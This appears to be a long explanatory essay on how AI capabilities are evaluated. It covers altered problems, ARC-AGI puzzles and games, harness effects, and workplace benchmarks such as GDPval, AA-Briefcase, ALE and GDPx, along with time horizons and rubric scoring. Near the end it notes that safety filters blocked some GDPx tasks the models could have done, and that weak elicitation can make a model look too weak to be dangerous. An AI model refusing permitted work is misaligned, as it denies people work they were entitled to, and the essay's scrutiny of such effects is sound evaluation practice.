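An evaluator who can't write enough new items can alter old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. All the models tested did worse when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added remarks that had no bearing on the answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. When a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, for example, some models subtracted the five.

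New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant remark can mislead people too, so these results were weaker evidence that language models couldn't reason than some readers thought. The models tested are also two years old. Evaluators still use the method. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark built from ARC-AGI puzzles, uses programs called Re-ARC generators to make new versions of published puzzles on demand. Each version keeps the rule of the original, so a system that has learned the rule only has to apply it again.

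Inventing a language changes more than the numbers. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described made-up languages to five models and gave no examples of correct output. They wanted cases in which the instruction pointed one way and the habits of ordinary text pointed the other. In one experiment they used pairs of letters that are rare in English, and ran each model 50 times in each of three conditions:

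- The model wrote an ordinary English story.
- The prompt listed the rare pairs, but the model still had to write an ordinary English story.
- The prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the median share of rare pairs in the output was zero in the first condition, 0.2 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the third. OLMo and a version of Qwen that reasons before answering showed the same pattern. If these models had only echoed unusual text in the prompt, the last two conditions would have given similar results. The exception was Llama, the only one of the five models not trained to follow instructions, whose output in the last two conditions was statistically indistinguishable.

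The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so copying is an unlikely explanation. But the tasks are closer to a new combination of known steps than to a new kind of task, because the prompt states the rules, and children's word games and simple codes also involve building words from odd parts. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when familiar text would favor a different response, not that they understand as people do.

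### Research problems

Researchers regularly produce questions that nobody has published, and evaluators can use these to test AI systems on new problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own work. They already had the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time, so that nobody could look them up while other people tried the questions on AI systems.

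An unpublished question can also be less new than its author thinks. A mathematician may need a small result that someone else proved decades ago in different notation, and a model that has read the old paper can adapt its proof. Experts then have to judge whether the model came up with the proof itself or adapted an existing one, and they may not know the old paper either.

Open problems go a step further, because they have no known answers that could leak. They have become more attractive as models have run out of hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's flagship model, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. FrontierMath Erdős, from the same month, uses open problems instead. It is named after Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left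 hundreds of them.

Calling a problem "open" means only that mathematicians haven't noticed a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, replied that he had marked them open because he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not solved the problems itself. Failure on an open problem is also hard to interpret, since the problem may be too hard for anyone or the conjecture may be false.

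### Intelligence as efficiency

All these methods try to stop a system from getting credit for what it already knew. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, also accounted for prior knowledge in his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a learning system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. If two systems each win 80 per cent of their matches at a new board game, one after ten practice matches and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled. But the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

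A high score therefore means little until someone has discounted prior knowledge and practice, because a developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough of either. Chollet also gave a formula. Leaving out its weights and averages, each task that a system masters counts towards its intelligence in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what its training examples show. Priors are how much of the solution it started with, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while practising. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system.

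Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It is meant to put all test-takers in roughly the same position. Each test task should be new to everyone, so practice helps less. The tasks rely only on what he called core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects and counting, which he considered innate in people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, questions whether anyone can measure generalisation at all. It's also unclear how ARC accounts for what a language model learned before the test. A model may have read trillions of words before attempting its first puzzle. Whether that reading counts as priors or as experience, it belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula and should lower the result, but an ARC score leaves it out. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems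 with similar accuracy on ARC could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That figure comes from comparing cost and performance, which doesn't account for prior learning either.

For an employer, the most important objection to testing models on unseen tasks is that most useful work is familiar. An accountant's hundredth tax return is much like the first ninety-nine, and a client would rather have an accountant with that practice than a quick learner doing a first return. Models have also done impressive work while scoring badly on ARC. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but the model's first score on the latest ARC benchmark was 7.8 per cent.

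Chollet's definition allows for this because it separates skill from intelligence, so a low ARC score is a poor reason to doubt a system's skill at work it has practised. The score may be more relevant to the unfamiliar parts of a familiar job, such as preparing the tax return of a client who moved abroad twice in one year.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, which is narrower than the efficiency Chollet had in mind. The history of the ARC-AGI series gives some evidence on this.

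### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, each task is a small puzzle on a coloured grid. A few pairs of grids show a "before" and an "after", and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task. Here is an invented example, much smaller than most real ones, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
First example         Second example        Test
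3 0 0     0 0 0       0 4 0     0 0 0       6 0 2
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 4 0       0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 5     3 0 5       0 7 0     0 7 0       6 0 0
```

The second example shows that the coloured cells fall until they land on whatever is below them, though the first alone might suggest that they all move to the bottom row. Under this rule, the upper 6 in the test lands on the lower 6, and the 2 falls to the bottom. A person who sees this has learned a rule from two examples, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wanted to measure.

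Untrained people could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, but in May 2025 the best AI score was 3.0 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, reports that the best entry in that year's public competition scored 24 per cent on a private set. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

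A system doesn't need wide knowledge to do well on ARC-AGI-1, the older set. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model scored about 76 per cent on the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each, but about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

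So a model designed around the layout of ARC puzzles can get a good score on ARC-AGI-1 by practising on them. This supports the worry that a good score shows only aptitude for one class of puzzle, at least for the first version. The same approach scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2, so the leading models' 90 per cent there is harder to explain by such practice, though practice on a much larger scale could still explain it.

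### Games without instructions

Chollet and his colleagues changed the format in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without stated rules or goals (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the likely goal and plan how to reach it.

A model may already know a game even when the instructions are left out. *DiG-bench* (2026), another benchmark of games with hidden rules, lists several related tests, one of which includes NetHack. NetHack dates from 1987, and its players have documented it in enormous detail, so a model may already know its rules. ARC Prize therefore built its games from scratch. It published 25 as a demonstration and uses hidden ones for its official scores.

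The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation planned to stop runs that used more than five times the human number of actions.

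Under this scoring, a total below 1 per cent means that a model finished hardly any levels. Once a model can finish levels, its score climbs steeply, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score for a level, up to the maximum.

People solved all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The first AI results were close to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in The Decoder's launch report, with 0.37 per cent, and an April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper raised the best score to 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did no better at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in late July.

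In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent on the hidden games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. No model had reached 1 per cent on the benchmark in the spring, and the higher score leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

### How much the harness explains

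The same model produced both September scores, so the difference between them comes from the test conditions. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

In July, OpenAI had examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

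| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | no official score in July |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which exaggerates the advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the memory features on and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Keeping its earlier work improved this model's score more than extra reasoning did.

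A harness that contains knowledge of the games is a different sort of help from memory features, and scores achieved with one mostly reflect what the people who wrote it know about the games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a special harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness into which the foundation's staff put as much human insight as they could, and which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games in April.

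Chollet makes the same distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. By that standard Astra's 99.9 per cent is a fair result, because nobody had told it how the games worked. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter better indicates what customers can get from Astra.

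The harness can't explain the whole rise. With the Standard harness, official scores rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra within about two months, and most of that gain must come from the model.

### Practice or wider ability

Developers could have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic could have had people label good moves, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. The Decoder had no direct evidence that Anthropic did this, and the company hadn't explained Opus 5's gain.

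Indirect evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was statistically tied with those of two other models. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on one genre of puzzle. If so, Opus 5 gained most where the kind of task was familiar and least where the combination of rules was new.

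Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize disagreed about what the two puzzles showed. He argued that the conventional one might not test newness at all, and that a bad result on a single odd game could be a quirk, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. He wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Ning later said that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right for this model.

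The case for wider ability is somewhat stronger with Astra. With the memory features on, it took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra also kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. It was not reciting a stored solution, because it wrote down the rules of a hidden game and then planned from them.

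But a model may still have practised the technique. The action count covers only what happens inside the test, so it can't distinguish a model that learns quickly from one that has already played a hundred thousand similar games in training. Chollet originally asked for scores to be discounted for such practice, but ARC-AGI-3 can't do this because outsiders don't know what the leading companies' models trained on.

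Results on earlier versions of the benchmark are a reason for caution. At the same reasoning setting, Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 88.3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 uses harsher scoring, and the harness may have affected the score, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure lost ability. Still, near-mastery of the grid puzzles didn't fully carry over to a new format from the same designers. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

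The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that the best models can now learn the rules of a small game nobody has explained to them, but much weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar work in general. An evaluator could learn more by running successive models under the same harness on a kind of task with no public examples, and checking whether newer models improve as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

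Another useful measure is whether a model retains what it learns. *Continual-ARC*, published in November 2026, points out that ARC measures learning only within a single episode. It gives a system a long stream of tasks to test whether the system retains a skill from one task when a similar task comes up, and whether that skill helps with related tasks it has never seen.

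## How performance tasks are set and run

Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 test how well a system learns something unfamiliar, but they resemble few jobs. To find out whether a system can do paid work, evaluators collect tasks from people who do that work. The score can depend on what evaluators tell the system, which files and tools they give it, and when they stop it.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a useful case to follow from start to finish because *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the steps in detail.

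### From occupation to brief

OpenAI's researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, and in each sector looked for the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, with more weight for tasks that were frequent, important or relevant to the job. GPT-4o classified the tasks as digital or non-digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include property managers, estate agents and compliance officers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

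OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished product. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI's reported results come from 220 of them, five per occupation. It published the requests and files for these 220, so later models may have trained on them.

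In an invented example, a property manager asks a model for a two-page report to the owner of a block of flats, explaining why repair costs rose last year. The manager attaches a ledger and a list of leases, says which ledger entries count as repairs, and asks for one chart. The model must return a PDF and the spreadsheet it is based on. For the first tests, OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and ran Claude through Anthropic's ordinary web application so it could create files.

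Half of the 220 tasks took an expert five hours or less, and the longest took 100 hours. They are much closer to office work than exam questions are, but they cover only part of each job. The researchers left out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. They could therefore include the property manager's report but not a phone call to a tenant who has stopped paying. The tasks cover about 14 per cent of the relevant job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

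### Blind comparison with an expert's work

GDPval has no answer key, so experts grade the work. In a property management task, for example, a property manager sees the brief, the files and two unlabelled reports, one by another property manager and one by the model, and chooses the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI collected three attempts from each model at each task, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not fully blind, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

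To find out how often graders agreed, the researchers counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated

agreement = average of (1 − the difference between two graders' verdicts)

Human graders scored 71 per cent on this measure. Two graders choosing at random between a win and a loss would score 50, so experts quite often disagreed about which piece of work was better. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 66 per cent of the time, and less often when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models. One grader's verdict on one task is therefore weak evidence, though some of this disagreement averages out over 220 tasks.

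Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, where graders judged 47.6 per cent of its work to be as good as the expert's or better. Its documents and slides looked better than those of the other models, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Win rates were highest on tasks that took people under two hours, and fell as tasks got longer.

When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. They rated about 29 per cent of the sample as bad or worse, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, a rating that covers dangerous errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

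A model that often wins may still save little time, because someone has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took only a few minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent in this analysis. If the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task from scratch when the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an expert could repair an acceptable draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the consequences of a catastrophic mistake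 that the reviewer misses.

Scores soon rose, and less than three months after the launch, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a blog post about the benchmark, discussed a reported win rate of 70.9 per cent. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a figure that also counts ties, so anyone comparing scores has to check which one they are reading.

More recent results use a different scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reruns the GDPval tasks, gives models web access and a command line, and compares their work. It turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. In its late-2026 table, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5 rank 13th to 15th with 1741, 1733 and 1730 points, and margins of error of around 20 points. The ratings don't measure how the models' work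 compares with an expert's.

### Tasks with an incomplete brief

GDPval's briefs contain nearly all the information needed for the task, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is and where to look for the relevant information. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of providing less context by cutting the briefs to 42 per cent of their length, omitting details such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter briefs and had particular trouble working out the context.

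Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, made a similar criticism of GDPval and two other benchmarks. One was *APEX-Agents* (2026), in which agents carry out tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, using files and applications in a simulated workplace. The best agent scored 24 per cent at launch. Brand and Burnham expected progress on all three benchmarks to come with greater practical usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole job.

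The third was the Remote Labor Index, which consists of about 250 projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The projects take hours or days, and people judge the results. They are real paid jobs, but a client who hires a stranger online usually has to write down what the stranger needs to know.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models must search for context as part of the task. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each of which runs over several simulated weeks. Together, the projects have nearly 2,000 source files, some of which contradict each other. The files include collections with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. If a task like this involved a property report, the model might be told only to explain why costs rose. It would then have to find an email from March saying that someone had entered the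 boiler invoice twice.

A model can take up to 500 turns per task, and can hand in its work or give up at any point. It starts each task without the work it handed in for earlier weeks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can build on its own work over a project. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best results, but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3 per cent). On 31 tasks no model met more than half of the criteria.

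The models had to search for information, which explains part of this result. The stronger models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that needed only the brief, and about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files. This drop suggests that searching makes the work harder, though checks that need many files may be harder in other ways too. The models also failed almost half of the checks that needed only the brief, so even a perfect search would have left many tasks incomplete.

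Newer models have since taken the lead. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. The rating combines the share of criteria met with comparisons between models, so it doesn't show how many tasks either model fully completed. The 3 per cent figure is six months old and probably understates what the current leaders can do.

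### Checks without human graders

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* (ALE) to cover many more fields than earlier benchmarks without relying on human grading, which is slow. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. At launch, 323 of the tasks still needed a final check, and the researchers published only 150 tasks to limit contamination.

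Each ALE task goes through these steps:

1. An expert submits a finished project that took days or weeks, with its files, the software used, the expected product and a way to check it.
2. Reviewers accept the project or send it back for changes.
3. Engineers set up a virtual computer with the files and software, write the scoring program and try the task themselves.
4. A committee of experts checks the reference answer, and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient.
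5. The agent receives the description and works through the screen, mouse, keyboard and typed commands for up to five hours. It can't see the reference answer.
6. The scoring program compares the agent's files with the reference.

Automatic scoring limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unsuitable task, because it has no answer to check against. They prefer asking the agent to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions. The property report would probably become a request for the corrected repair total in a particular spreadsheet cell, which is easier to score than the written explanation the owner wanted.

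In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 24.0 per cent of tasks in Codex, the company's own harness. The main combinations of model and harness averaged below 1 per cent on the hardest group of tasks. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 per cent. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 43.4 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.6 per cent.

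Version 1.1 uses a different list of 122 public tasks, which accounts for some of that rise. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* table for an earlier list of 147, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 per cent and Astra 34.2. Both models used the same harness in the later table, so most of their gains of 5 and 8 points probably come from the change of tasks. The public tasks date from June, so newer models may also have been trained on some of them.

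The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026. Its tasks are long and require the model to search a large amount of material. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, GDPx covers eleven fields and normally allows eight hours per task. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files.

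Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the total is an average over three attempts with equal weight for each field, and that some fields use pass-or-fail scoring while others give partial marks. The 12 per cent is therefore not the share of tasks that Opus completed. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, so Opus must have averaged nearly 15 per cent over the other nine fields.

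These models may still be able to do some legal work despite scoring zero in law. Gemini 4 Argon completed 46 per cent of tasks on a separate legal benchmark run by Snorkel AI. Results can differ this much between tests of the same profession because their makers choose different tasks and standards for passing. GDPx also has a possible conflict of interest. Tamindir reports that the 14 companies that wrote its tasks sell training data to AI developers. If a company sells similar tasks to one developer, that developer's model gets practice that the others don't.

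### Time horizons

Scores from benchmarks with different tasks are hard to compare. METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses results in terms of how long tasks take people. It collects tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours of human work, most of them in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. A simple way to write the curve is

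chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50 per cent.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 1. The curve then gives it an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent chance on one that takes four hours. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would care more about the 15-minute figure than the 60-minute horizon. METR also reports horizons at 80 per cent success.

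The hours in METR's time horizon are the time a person would need for a task, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. People often misread the horizon as how long a model can keep working. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task in three minutes, or run all night and fail.

Human time measures difficulty only roughly. Copying 500 figures from one table to another and finding the flaw in a proof might each take a person an hour, but a short program could do the copying in less than a second. The result also depends on who is timed. A programmer new to a piece of software needs longer to fix it than someone who maintains it every day, so the same model gets a longer time horizon if the times come from newcomers.

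The curve also assumes that tasks get harder for the model fairly steadily as they get longer. GDPval's results fit that assumption, since win rates fell as tasks got longer. But METR's tasks, like GDPval's, are mostly self-contained, and a model with a four-hour horizon on them may have a much shorter one on tasks that require searching through thousands of emails. Estimates for the strongest models are also uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them.

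### How the set-up changes the score

All these results depend on the harness, and changing it can move a model's score more than months of progress do. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

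Sun and colleagues ran several models on ALE in more than one harness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each combination of model and harness fully passed. A dash means they reported no result.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, by OpenAI | 24.0 | 7.2 | – |
| ALE-Claw, by the ALE researchers | 23.0 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| OpenClaw | 21.1 | 20.5 | 15.1 |
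| Cursor | 20.7 | – | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, by Anthropic | – | – | 13.2 |

The choice of harness affects how the models compare. In Codex, GPT-5.5 passed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, but in OpenClaw the two were almost level. GPT-5.4's result in Codex is so far below its others that a technical fault may be responsible. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 6 points in OpenClaw and by almost nothing in Cursor. A company's own harness wasn't always the best for its model, since Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code than in Cursor.

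Sun and colleagues estimated that, among well-built systems, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness. The harness alone is therefore unlikely to produce a large gap between two models, but it can produce a gap of a few points.

A model's results also depend on its instructions. Many of GPT-5's early GDPval documents had formatting faults, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that included an instruction to turn each finished page into an image and look at it before handing in the work. GPT-5 could already inspect its work this way, but it did so in only 15 per cent of runs before the new prompt and 97 per cent after. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and the win rate rose by 5 points.

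On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis similarly found that the models with the best-presented work checked it far more often. Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its work 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks and often handed in files it had never looked at. This doesn't prove that checking caused the better presentation, but GPT-5's improvement on GDPval makes it likely.

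Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same open-source harness, Stirrup, much as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. A single harness may suit some models better than others. On GDPx, SemiAnalysis ran each model in its maker's harness where possible, using Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for Astra, so its scores measure the model and harness together.

Outsiders can check these effects only if they can rebuild the set-up. Arora points out that OpenAI published GDPval's tasks without the harness it had used, so anyone who reruns them and gets a different score can't tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

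### Reading a failure

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a system's best performance in a test. When elicitation is poor, a system may fail a task it can do. On ALE, Opus 4.7 passed about 20 of the 152 public tasks in Claude Code and about 31 in Cursor. Some of that difference may be chance, but an evaluator who had tried only Claude Code would probably have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do several of the tasks.

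Poor elicitation makes a failure less informative. In the earlier invented example, a failed repair lowered the evaluator's estimated probability that the system was capable from 50 to 25 per cent. If a poorly designed harness halves the success rate of capable systems from 70 to 35 per cent, the same failure lowers that probability only to about 42 per cent.

A model can also fail a task by refusing it. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra moves into first place if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are excluded. A low score in those fields may mean that the filter blocked a task the model could have done. The score is still correct for a customer who will use the model with its filters on.

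Records of a system's actions can help separate these causes. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and about three-quarters involved misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when the task needed specialist software. The researchers concluded that the main weakness was a lack of professional knowledge. Only 3.8 per cent of all ALE runs hit the five-hour limit, so more time would probably not have helped much. But the better result in Cursor suggests that the harness also affected the model's choice of approach, so missing knowledge can't explain every failure.

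Before claiming that a system can't do something, an evaluator has to try more than one harness, improve the instructions after reading failed runs, and raise the time and token limits until the score stops rising. The evaluator should make these changes on practice tasks, because instructions tuned to the test tasks can give away part of the solution. Even then, someone else may find a better set-up later. That possibility matters most when a developer uses a failure as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous, since a determined user may work harder than the developer did to get the model to succeed.

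## How finished work is judged against criteria

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice answer simply by comparing it with the answer key, but no key could list every acceptable report on a block of flats. Evaluators score finished work in four main ways, and many benchmarks combine them.

| Method | How it would work for the property manager's report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program compares the repair total in the spreadsheet with the correct figure | They cover only what someone has written a check for |
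| Weighted rubric | A grader marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet and adds up the points | The score depends on the choice of criteria and weights |
| Overall expert judgement | A property manager reads the report and gives it a mark, or decides whether it can go to the owner | Experts often disagree |
| Pairwise comparison | A property manager reads two reports and picks the better one | The better report may still be unusable |

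### Scoring one report

In an invented example, a model writes a report giving last year's repair costs as £64,000 and a leaking roof as the cause of most of the rise. The cause is correct, but the total should be £58,000, because someone had entered a £6,000 boiler invoice twice and the model counted both entries. The evaluator wrote the rubric before seeing the report.

| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
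|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct total for repairs | 5 | Unmet | 0 |
| Names the main cause of the rise | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Lists the ledger entries behind the explanation | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Includes one chart that matches the spreadsheet | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Keeps to two pages | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Blames a tenant without evidence | −3 | Did not happen | 0 |

The grader works out the score in four steps:

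1. Decide on each criterion separately, without considering the report as a whole.
2. Add the weights of the positive criteria that the report meets, which gives 10.
3. Subtract the penalty for any negative criterion that applies. None does here.
4. Divide by the total of the positive weights, which is 15. The score is 67 per cent.

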